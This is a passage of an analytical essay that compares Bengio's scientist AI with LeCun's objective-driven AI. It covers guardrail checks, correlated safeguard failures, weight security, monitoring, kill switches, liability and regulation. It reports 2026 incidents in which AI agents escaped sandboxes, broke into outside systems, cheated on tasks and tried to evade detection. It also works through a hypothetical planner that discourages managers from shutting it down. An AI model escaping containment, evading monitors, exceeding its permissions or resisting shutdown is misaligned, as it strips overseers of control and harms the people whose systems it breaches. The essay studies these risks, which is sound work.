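Software is a good place to start because the world model can be very accurate. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the processor, whereas nobody has a comparable description of the ground under a city. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Larger systems needed far more proof work, which was the main obstacle, but AI agents can now do much of it.

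As Ammann points out, people then have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and must audit them with great care. Her thesis gives one possible specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to LawZero's comparison with withholding the action. LawZero's check estimates this probability for one action at a time and can handle harms that nobody can express in mathematics, whereas a proof can cover all actions together but only for harms that somebody has expressed that way.

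### Filtering a model that may be more capable

Some computer scientists doubt that any outside check can do what LawZero wants. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient outside filter can reliably catch harmful inputs or outputs. They also prove that this can be true of an output filter even if it has more computing power than the model.

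Ball and colleagues use the result to pose a dilemma for scientist AI. If the guardrail is less capable than the agent it checks, it can miss harmful proposals. Bengio's team accepted in 2025 that the guardrail must match the agent's intelligence. But Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then still use the untrusted agent, since a trusted model with the same abilities could do the work itself, probably at a similar cost.

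The theorem shows that undetectable harm is possible but doesn't estimate how often it would occur. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. How much this matters depends on what the agent can output, since a harmful plan is much easier to hide in a 100,000-line program than in a few valve settings.

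A guardrail can also respond to harm that it can't detect in individual cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 programs of a certain kind contains hidden sabotage, and no filter can identify which ones. An honest predictor would give each program a 0.1% chance of sabotage, and the check would block them all or pass them all, depending on the threshold. Blocking them all is safe but rejects 999 good programs for every sabotaged one. The check works only while the predictor's estimate of the rate is accurate, and an agent that had begun to sabotage its work deliberately would change that rate.

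Their question about the untrusted agent has a partial answer. Finding a good plan for a city's water may take a search through thousands of candidates, while checking one takes two queries to the predictor. A model can therefore evaluate plans well without being able to find them efficiently. Companies also already use agents that LawZero didn't build, and a check that works on those would be useful immediately. But if someone can build a planner on top of the predictor that works as well as those agents, Ball and colleagues are right that the untrusted agent becomes unnecessary. LawZero's research on agentic extensions is heading toward such a planner.

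The other half of the dilemma is that a guardrail may be less capable than the strongest agents. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect a scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future. If they are right, companies will keep using the stronger agents, and a weaker model will have to check them.

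### Layers that fail together

Because any one safeguard has limits, developers often add more. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single safeguard.

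Most real cases lie in between. Suppose half of each layer's failures have a common cause that strikes 5% of the time and defeats every layer. In the remaining 95% of cases, each layer fails independently 5.3% of the time, which brings its total to 10%. Two layers then fail together with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half the failures have a common cause |
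| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

After the second layer, adding more of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

This problem affects LawZero's check most directly when the planner uses the same predictor. If the predictor underestimates the contamination risk of a 30% pressure cut and the planner therefore proposes the cut, the check will underestimate the risk too. The check can still catch a planner whose objective leaves out contamination, so it protects against a bad objective much better than against a bad prediction. The same applies to LeCun's design if its guardrail objectives and a later check share one world model.

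A check on another company's agent should share fewer errors with that agent. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The methods that fit easily into current language model training, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, shared almost all of their weaknesses. Scientist AI had one clear weakness, the loss of capability, and two uncertain ones: it might not cope with extreme or sudden advances in AI, and a guardrail might collude with the agent it checks. Dung and Mai think a predictor without goals would probably not collude, but they leave the question open.

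They call their analysis exploratory, and it may overstate the safety of scientist AI in one respect. They count scientist AI as safe from dangerous generalization because it doesn't rely on alignment training, but a predictor can still learn a false rule that fits all its data. If the agent learned from the same documents, it might learn the same false rule.

The water company could measure how much the failures of two checks overlap by running both on 1,000 plans that its engineers know to be dangerous. If each check missed 100 plans, about 10 would get past both if the failures were independent, and about 53 if half of each check's misses had a common cause. The company would learn little from this test about dangers that its engineers hadn't thought of, which are the ones most likely to get past both checks.

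To reduce the overlap, the water company would have to build the second check differently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects objects separately with cameras, radar and laser sensors. The water company could use a hydraulic model that engineers wrote by hand, or a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing too far. Retraining the same network from a new random start would help less, because both versions would share the faults in their data, as the predictors in Tian's ensemble do.

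Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour methods with different weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same situations. For example, if the company pairs its first check with an independent one that fails 20% of the time, both fail in 2% of cases. If the second check instead fails only 10% of the time but shares half its failures with the first, both fail in 5.3% of cases.

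## Controlling who can connect a planner to the model

The cost terms, limits and guardrail checks are ordinary code, so whoever runs the system can change them. Suppose a consultant leaves the water company with a copy of its world model and scaffold. He can set the guardrail objective's weight to zero and delete the line that calls the check. The model's predictions will be as accurate for him as they were for the company, and he can write a new planning loop around it in an afternoon.

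Bengio and colleagues want laws and treaties, as well as technical safeguards, to stop people from deploying dangerous agents. They expect some operators to deploy them because they don't understand the risk, others because they think the profit is worth it, and a few because they want machines to replace humanity. A large fine might deter the operators who want profit, but it would do little to deter the last group.

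### Guarding the weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't take the file back. If the developer keeps the file secret, outsiders can connect a planner only through whatever service the developer offers.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the usual protections: encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and restricting outgoing connections from the machines that run the model. The last works best for large models because they take longer to copy. At one megabyte per second, copying a language model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 11.6 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying the largest RoboJEPA model, with 8 billion parameters, takes a little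 over two hours. A model of one city's pipes might take up a gigabyte, which could be copied in 17 minutes. Restricting outgoing connections would therefore probably protect a general predictor of the kind LawZero plans better than the smaller world models that robot planners use today.

Employees with legitimate access can defeat these measures, and so can outsiders who steal credentials or find a flaw in the security software. A developer can limit the damage by giving most users a narrower model. Bengio and colleagues describe training such a model on limited data for one task, or distilling it from a general model by training it to copy that model's answers in one field. Someone who stole a model limited to water networks could use it to plan an attack on one, but not to design a weapon.

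### Answering queries without handing over the model

A developer can keep the model's weights private and let customers send queries to a monitored service. Every turn of a customer's planning loop then passes through the developer's computers, where software can refuse a query, record it or suspend the account.

Some planners would be easy to spot. Tian and colleagues tested one on the Wall task that needed 9,000 predictions for a single search. An engineer might ask the water model 50 questions a day, so thousands of queries that differ only in the proposed valve settings would stand out. But a scaffold that queries the model for what a capable agent would do next needs only one query per step, and its traffic could look like an ordinary conversation. A provider that wanted to prevent both would have to judge how each answer would be used, and a careful user can spread the work over several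 accounts or describe it misleadingly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company controls access to its models. According to the detailed summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse after a model's release and can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also reserves some abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for customers it has vetted.

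The reviewers also look for unauthorised distillation, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy that no service controls. An honest, calibrated predictor would be unusually easy to copy. Suppose a pipe has a 5% chance of bursting on a certain kind of night. Estimating that chance from the company's repair logs to within roughly one percentage point would take records of about 475 such nights, while the predictor gives the number in one answer. The service could make copying harder by rounding its answers to the nearest 5%, but then a plan with a 2% risk of contamination would come back as 0% and pass the company's 1% check.

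### Limits on tools and the network

Even if the weights remain with the developer and the service works, the developer still has to control what its own models can reach. OpenAI tightened these limits in 2026 after a model under test got out of its isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI now uses different safeguards at three stages. During research, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Once employees use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on software that blocks dangerous requests. After public release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across accounts.

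During research, frontier models train with no live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, each one runs inside three barriers: a sandbox that restricts its permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the host computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

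OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central switch, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch acts where the computers generate the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function into the scaffold. This is an advantage over a guardrail check, which works only if the scaffold calls it. Output also stops if the switch itself fails.

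The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, though, and deciding can take much longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running. Stopping it took 2.5 hours in total, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had also decided sooner, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds. Stopping the output also isn't enough when the planner controls machinery. The water company's valve would stay where the last command put it, and a separate controller would have to return the pressure to a safe level.

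Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A competitor that skipped it could train more cheaply.

None of this restrains the consultant, who runs his copy at home, but he still needs a way to act. The water company can configure its valves to accept only signed commands from its own control room, and banks and laboratories can check who is placing an order. These checks protect the target whichever model the attacker has. They weaken as models get better at breaking into computers, and they do little against someone who only needs to persuade people.

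### Rules for agents, and who pays for the damage

Governments can also require anyone who deploys an agent to register it, keep logs, have a person approve certain actions or install a way to switch it off. Stan reported that American lawmakers were pushing for such switches in September 2026. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require model developers, hosting companies, businesses that deploy models and users to secure the systems they control.

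Rules like these work on organisations that an inspector can find. A city can visit its water company, read the planner's logs and test whether the engineers study the settings they approve, but it can't inspect an unregistered loop on a private computer. The rules also need a definition of an agent, and because agency comes in degrees, a company could escape many definitions by having an employee click "approve" every night.

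Liability leaves more of the choice of precautions to the operator, who pays if the agent causes harm and so has a reason to find the cheapest effective one. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, so a firm that bought a predictor, turned it into an agent and sold the result could be liable as the agent's manufacturer. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

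Legal liability deters an operator only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm with assets of $10 million can earn $1 million by deploying an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm can lose at most its $10 million, so its expected payment is only $100,000 and it can still expect a profit. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would charge for the risk or refuse to cover it. Neither damages nor insurance payouts would help if the harm were so large that no courts survived to award damages.

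### How long a closed model stays ahead

All of a developer's controls stop working when somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Several companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards built into these models, and the companies cannot recall them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026. It became available as a service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. For 12 days, Moonshot controlled who used the model, and then it deliberately gave up that control.

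Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the model's score on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open model, and had reached 93 days by 3 December. Other major open-weight releases since 2024 were about two to six months behind when they appeared. The method ignores unreleased closed models, so the gap to the best models in existence may be longer.

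The measured gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses an index of cybersecurity tests built by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored about what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published this in October, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two figures compare different models at different dates as well as different skills. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on the institute's newest simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. That is a gap of about five months. The institute had estimated four to seven months in July, and six to ten through most of 2025.

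How far open models appear to lag depends a good deal on the tests used. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to unfamiliar work. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but Raschka puts that model 130 days behind, further than Kimi K3.1 Pro was on its release.

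On any of these measures, keeping one model closed delays general access to its abilities by months. Whether that is enough depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. Software companies can fix many flaws in three months, but a city would need years to replace its old valve controllers. Users may also be slow to install software fixes. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

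No one has measured a lag for scientist AI, because LawZero has not yet trained its predictor. Anyone who wants a predictor for a planner can already download a language model, so restricting access to LawZero's predictor prevents harm only if it is better for planning than the models freely available. If Dung and Mai are right that a scientist AI will lag behind ordinary models, restricting access would protect the public very little at first, and would matter more if the design succeeded. AMI Labs, which wants to work through open source, may choose a lag of zero for at least some of its world models.

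### Whether the law follows the model or its use

A delay of a few months helps most if governments use it, but the two camps disagree about what governments should do. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 *Science* article, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued for stopping the most dangerous agents before anyone builds them. They were concerned with systems that choose plans by how well the plans are expected to serve a goal over a long period. They argued that testing doesn't settle whether such a system is safe, because a sufficiently capable one could recognise the test and behave well until it was over. They proposed that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

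Those resources include powerful pretrained models. By this reasoning, once LawZero's predictor was good enough, a government would have to control it too, even though it has no goals, because it would be most of what someone needs to build a forbidden agent.

LeCun has argued for years that governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone. When California considered a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that holding developers liable for what other people build with their technology would stop them from developing it. On his view, the law should deal with a planner for a city's water system when someone proposes to use it there. He also expects defenders to have the advantage. In an interview with *Time* that year, he predicted that better AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, as police deal with criminals.

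Their disagreement depends largely on whether a regulator can still act after someone has connected the planner. A regulator can still act in the case of a water company, because it knows where the company and its valves are, and a week of bad tap water does terrible but limited harm. If someone secretly runs a capable agent that could copy itself elsewhere, a rule about applications may come too late.

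The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, whatever customers do with it. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act separately regulates systems for high-risk uses, including safety components in the water supply, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The rules for high-risk systems require human oversight and logs. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

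California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights.

| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Does connecting a planner trigger it? |
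| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules on models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Training compute, or a decision by the Commission | Not for the person who connects it |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | The system's provider and its user | A listed use, such as safety in water supply | Only if the use is listed |
| California's Act | The model's developer | Training compute and, for most duties, revenue above $500 million | No |

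The last column shows a gap: turning a predictor into an agent creates few new duties under either law if the scaffold's owner uses it for something that isn't on the high-risk list, such as trading or running a business by email. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold of a few hundred lines takes no training compute. A world model of one city's pipes would also fall far below both compute thresholds.

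Developers do have to consider how others will use their models. Blockport reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if new integrations increase the risk. This puts the duty on a company that may never learn what a customer has built. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further than either law and calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would address goals that training creates, but someone could still connect a planner afterwards without such a run.

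### The danger of having few owners

If access control works, a few companies or governments hold the most capable models, and LeCun considers this the greater danger. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and argues that a handful of companies should not control that information, just as a few owners should not control the press.

An honest predictor doesn't remove this worry, because when several forecasts would each come true if published, LawZero's scaffold still has to choose one. No single choice would matter much if thousands of organisations ran their own predictors, but if one company answered a whole country's questions about shortages, banks and elections, whoever wrote its rule for choosing forecasts would quietly influence all three. That company could also connect its own planner to the predictor and not let anyone else do so.

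The risk from releasing a dangerous model widely grows with the number of organisations that hold it. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing it to someone who will, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 0.5% with five holders, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. But when everyone has the model, defenders are as well equipped as attackers. Openness is therefore better where defenders can use the model to stop attacks effectively, and secrecy is better where a single successful attack would do irreparable harm.

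Cybersecurity is the best test so far. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing risks without causing a disaster. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, with little public evidence of new harm more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for the expensive repairs ahead. His evidence covers a few months in a field where defenders can issue patches. It is weak evidence about biological weapons because defenders can't patch against them.

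Some benefits of openness don't require publishing the weights. For example, a developer can let auditors inspect a predictor's training at the developer's premises. After the 2026 breakout, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on OpenAI's incident. A law could give such inspectors a right of entry, so a company couldn't choose who examines it. Inspectors can find out that an owner has connected its own planner, but someone outside the company would need the power to stop it.

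In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries, under shared oversight, so that no single government or company would control the most powerful systems. The laboratories could check one another and resist one that went wrong, but a thief could also try to steal a system from any of them.

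## Why the two camps put their effort in different places

Bengio and LeCun both rely on more than one safeguard, but they disagree about what should come first. Bengio wants guardrail checks and laws as well as an honest predictor, and LeCun wants secure sandboxes as well as guardrail objectives.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed building a non-agentic AI and using it to monitor and restrain agents, and said that governments would also have to regulate. Bengio and colleagues kept the same priorities in their 2026 paper. They prove their theorem about the predictor alone, specify a guardrail check for its answers, and leave deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds to other work.

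LeCun starts from what AI can't yet do. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. AMI Labs puts its main effort into building a world model that can do both. In this approach, safety comes from the cost functions that a planner minimizes using that model, and from ordinary engineering, such as limiting an agent's permissions and fixing vulnerabilities in its sandbox.

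| Place for effort | Scientist AI | Objective-driven AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Most of the effort, to make its answers honest | Much of the effort, to make its predictions good enough for planning |
| Planner and deployment | Guardrail checks first, auditable agentic scaffolds later | Guardrail objectives in the planner's cost, then secure sandboxes |
| Access | Laws and treaties against dangerous agents, and slower development | Rules for particular applications, with research left free |

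The two camps differ mostly because they disagree about four things: where dangerous goals come from, whether anyone can express harm as a cost function, whether AI has to act to be useful, and how soon and how badly people could lose control of it.

### Where dangerous goals come from

In his September 2026 post on that year's incidents, Bengio blames imitation of human text and the reinforcement learning that follows it, the same two training stages he and his team blame in their paper. During reinforcement learning, developers reward replies that human raters approve of, reasoning that reaches correct answers, and actions that complete tasks. After training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

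A system can go wrong even if nobody gives it a bad goal. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so a system that searches well for ways to finish tasks will tend to find these strategies. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses. In an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he pointed out that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as models get better at reasoning and planning. His account predicts this trend, but some of it could arise because developers also give better models harder tasks and more tools.

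LeCun expects a well-designed agent to pursue the goals that its designers specify. In objective-driven AI, the cost function defines the goal, and training the world model only improves its predictions. Like Bengio, he doesn't trust the training of today's language models. At the Seoul meeting, he said that users can get around a model's safety rules with certain prompts and that fine-tuning alone can hardly keep its behaviour within bounds, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). Both men therefore reject the industry's main safety method, though Bengio does so because he thinks it gives models goals.

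An explicit cost function doesn't prevent unwanted subgoals, though. Suppose the water company tells its planner to cut leakage by 25% by December and gives it an email account. The world model predicts that managers will review the planner in June and may switch it off, in which case leakage will fall by only 12%. Plans that discourage the managers from switching it off will therefore have a lower task cost, so the planner will favor them even though no engineer wrote that preference into the cost function and no training run rewarded it.

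The same example shows a limit of Bengio's remedy. A predictor trained without goals would forecast the June review just as honestly, and a planner connected to it would find the same plans. Consequence-invariant training therefore prevents a great deal of harm if the dangerous goals are in the model's weights, but much less if they arise from planning toward an ordinary task.

### What went wrong in 2026

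The agent incidents of 2026 are the best available evidence on this question. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bengio points out that some agents that year escaped to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. He expects such behaviour to become more severe unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

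LeCun blames the people who built the containment. He said in the *Fortune* interview that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

An escape needs both a model that tries to leave and a hole it can find. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, the model tries to leave in 1% of them, and it can find a hole in 2% of the sandboxes. The expected number of escapes is

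10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

Halving either percentage would halve the number of escapes, so each man has identified a real cause. But the two percentages may change differently as models improve. Bengio points out that a larger model trained for longer searches better. If the next model could find a hole in 10% of the same sandboxes, the developer should expect 10 escapes, and its engineers would have to close four fifths of those holes to get back to 2 escapes.

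Bengio's team would rather reduce the first percentage. Earlier proposals for a safe question-answering AI tried to contain an existing superintelligence, but Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI "within the box" so that it probably never develops preferences. LeCun's remedy has the advantage of being available now. Engineers can repair a sandbox in weeks, whereas nobody has yet trained a large model the way LawZero proposes.

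Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives evidence for both diagnoses. The company had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. This part of the evidence fits LeCun's account, since the tests called for break-ins and the people running them had left the models connected to the internet.

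Anthropic also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A careful human tester who saw such evidence would have stopped and asked. Unlike LeCun's account, Bengio's explains why the models carried on: training had rewarded them for completing tasks. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, so they are weak evidence for hidden agendas. Anthropic was judging its own models and test setup, and its assessment is more believable because it found fault with both.

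Neither design has faced such a test, because the agents involved were language models, without LawZero's training or LeCun's planner. But it's possible to work out what each design would have needed. Suppose an operator tells an agent that its target is a simulation, and such statements are true 99% of the time. The odds that the target is real start at 1 to 99. The agent then notices five independent signs, each of which is three times as likely on a real system. The odds become

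3⁵ × 1/99 = 243/99, or about 2.5,

which is a probability of 71%.

LawZero's training data would record the operator's statement as something somebody said, so a predictor trained on such records should let the evidence outweigh it. An agent that took the statement as fact would never reach a 71% chance that the target is real. LeCun's planner would need the same estimate. Suppose its objective gives a penalty of 100 points for breaking into a real system and a reward of 10 for finishing the test. If the model puts the chance that the target is real at 71%, the expected penalty is 71 points and the planner stops. If the model discounts the evidence and stays at 1%, the expected penalty is 1 point and the planner goes ahead. The guardrail objective would then fail for the same reason Claude did. Even an honest estimate of 71% would not stop the planner if its objective had no penalty for breaking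 in and nobody had added a guardrail check.

LeCun's own criticism of the AI labs makes his remedy look less reliable, because if the leading developers can't build a tight sandbox, a city's water company will probably struggle too. He also attributed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms partly to a lack of security expertise at companies that deploy agents. If 1,000 organisations run agents and 99% of them secure their sandboxes properly, ten still don't, and one weak sandbox is enough for a capable agent to escape. New incidents could therefore occur every year even if each one was preventable.

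### Whether anyone can write harm down as a cost

Bengio and LeCun tend to have different harms in mind. In LeCun's examples, a robot runs someone over or swings a kitchen knife near a person. One wrong action is enough to cause the harm, and a sensor can measure how close the robot came to the person. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single wrong prediction, such as an AI escaping human oversight.

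Each method would do badly on the harms the other addresses. The theorem about rare, coordinated errors doesn't cover the knife case, because a single error is enough to cause harm. A guardrail objective against "escaping oversight" has the problem Byrnes describes, since no sensor measures oversight and a network trained to score it may be wrong about plans unlike those in its training data.

LeCun expects future systems to check safety constraints before they act. He told the Seoul audience that this would not be simple but that engineers could solve it. He also said that, with suitable standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The comparison works well for a planner that can only turn valves, because its engineers can agree on what counts as failure and measure how often it happens, as aircraft engineers do. It works less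 well for an agent with access to email and money, because a planner tries thousands of plans and picks whichever one the cost function underrates. That search can lead it to weaknesses in the design, whereas turbulence does not select for weak points in a wing.

In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a statistical sign of intention: a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. This might help a monitor that has no complete list of harms. If an agent ended up outside its sandbox in 40 of 100 runs, when random mistakes would put it there once in a million runs, the monitor could raise an alarm without knowing the agent's goal. But a water planner that meets its leakage target every month shows the same sign, so someone still has to decide which aims are acceptable.

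### Whether useful AI has to act

LeCun said in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. He wants to close that gap, and a robot that only made predictions could not do chores.

Bengio's team sees plenty of value in prediction alone, for forecasting, generating hypotheses and other scientific work. This is plausible when people can act on the answers in time. The water company changes its pressure settings once a night, so an engineer can study each change. A robot arm that chooses ten actions a second makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour shift. If an engineer took five seconds to approve each choice, reviewing one shift would take 400 hours. The robot's builders therefore have to trust its planner, or at least an automatic check, from the first day.

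In his ICLR abstract, Bengio attributes the rapid progress of agents partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. A predictor that takes no actions won't remove the demand for agents, so LawZero also wants to use it to check the agents that other companies build.

Some agency may be necessary even for research. A scientist has to decide which hypothesis to pursue next and when to give it up, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that creative thought, for example, may require agency. They would put this agency in scaffolding code that people can audit, with the predictor checking what the code proposes. In his 2025 talk, Bengio had already described non-agentic AI as a first step toward safe agents. The two camps therefore disagree more about what developers should finish before AI acts than about whether it should act.

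LawZero can train and test its predictor before anyone relies on it to choose actions, and scientists could benefit from it in the meantime. AMI Labs can't postpone the planner as long, because a factory robot has to act to be useful.

### How soon and how badly

In October 2026, just after briefing the UN Security Council on the agent incidents, Bengio wrote researchers at the leading labs an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He called for a slowdown, and wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" and that he didn't expect sufficient government regulation in time. Four days later, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. He argued that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that it will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear.

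LeCun said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The incidents of 2026 happened in software, and a model would not need a robot to copy its own weights to an outside server, which is one of the harms that Bengio's team worries about. LeCun's case is stronger about what would have to follow, because controlling a country is much harder than breaking into a company's computers. He also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, since they have more resources and can share information more openly.

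Their disagreement also depends on whether people can safely learn from failures. Suppose agents cause 100 serious failures this year, and engineers learn enough from them to halve the number every year after that. The total will approach 200. If one failure in a million is irreparable, the chance of at least one irreparable failure among the 200 is 0.02%, and learning from accidents looks like a reasonable policy. If one in 1,000 is irreparable, the chance is 18%.

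Past incidents are weak evidence of which figure is closer. Even if twenty out of twenty failures were reparable, that would be statistically compatible with 14% of such failures being irreparable. Failures may also become more severe as agents become more capable, so even a long record of minor incidents would give limited reassurance.

Taken literally, Bengio's standard would rule out his own predictor, because the LawZero theorem can show at best that the probability of danger is small. The standard makes more sense as an argument for waiting until somebody can estimate that probability. Waiting also matters to his technical plan, because he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and LawZero's first working products aren't due until 2027. If dangerous agents arrived before a trained predictor did, developers would have to rely on the sandboxes, permissions and monitoring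 that LeCun recommends. LeCun sees less need for a slowdown because he expects engineers to have time to fix each problem as it appears.

### What the money pays for

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio puts it at more than $200 million, evidently in US dollars, and says that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, where LawZero will work with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

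AMI Labs raised a reported $1 billion in its seed round, its first investment from outside backers (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). That is nearly five times LawZero's new funding.

Neither sum measures spending on safety alone. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training makes the predictor both accurate and safe, so LawZero can't cleanly separate what it spends on safety from what it spends on capability. A stronger predictor would also be a better component for someone else's planner. AMI Labs raised its money to build world models, and the total doesn't show how much will go into guardrails.

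The sources of the money may matter more than the amounts. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that market and government pressures would not compromise its safety work, but two governments have now promised it several times what philanthropists gave at its launch. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment as strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", which suggests that his government wants a capable system as well as a safe one. AMI Labs' investors will eventually want revenue from its planned uses in robotics and industry, and most of those uses need a system that acts.

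### Where the two designs meet

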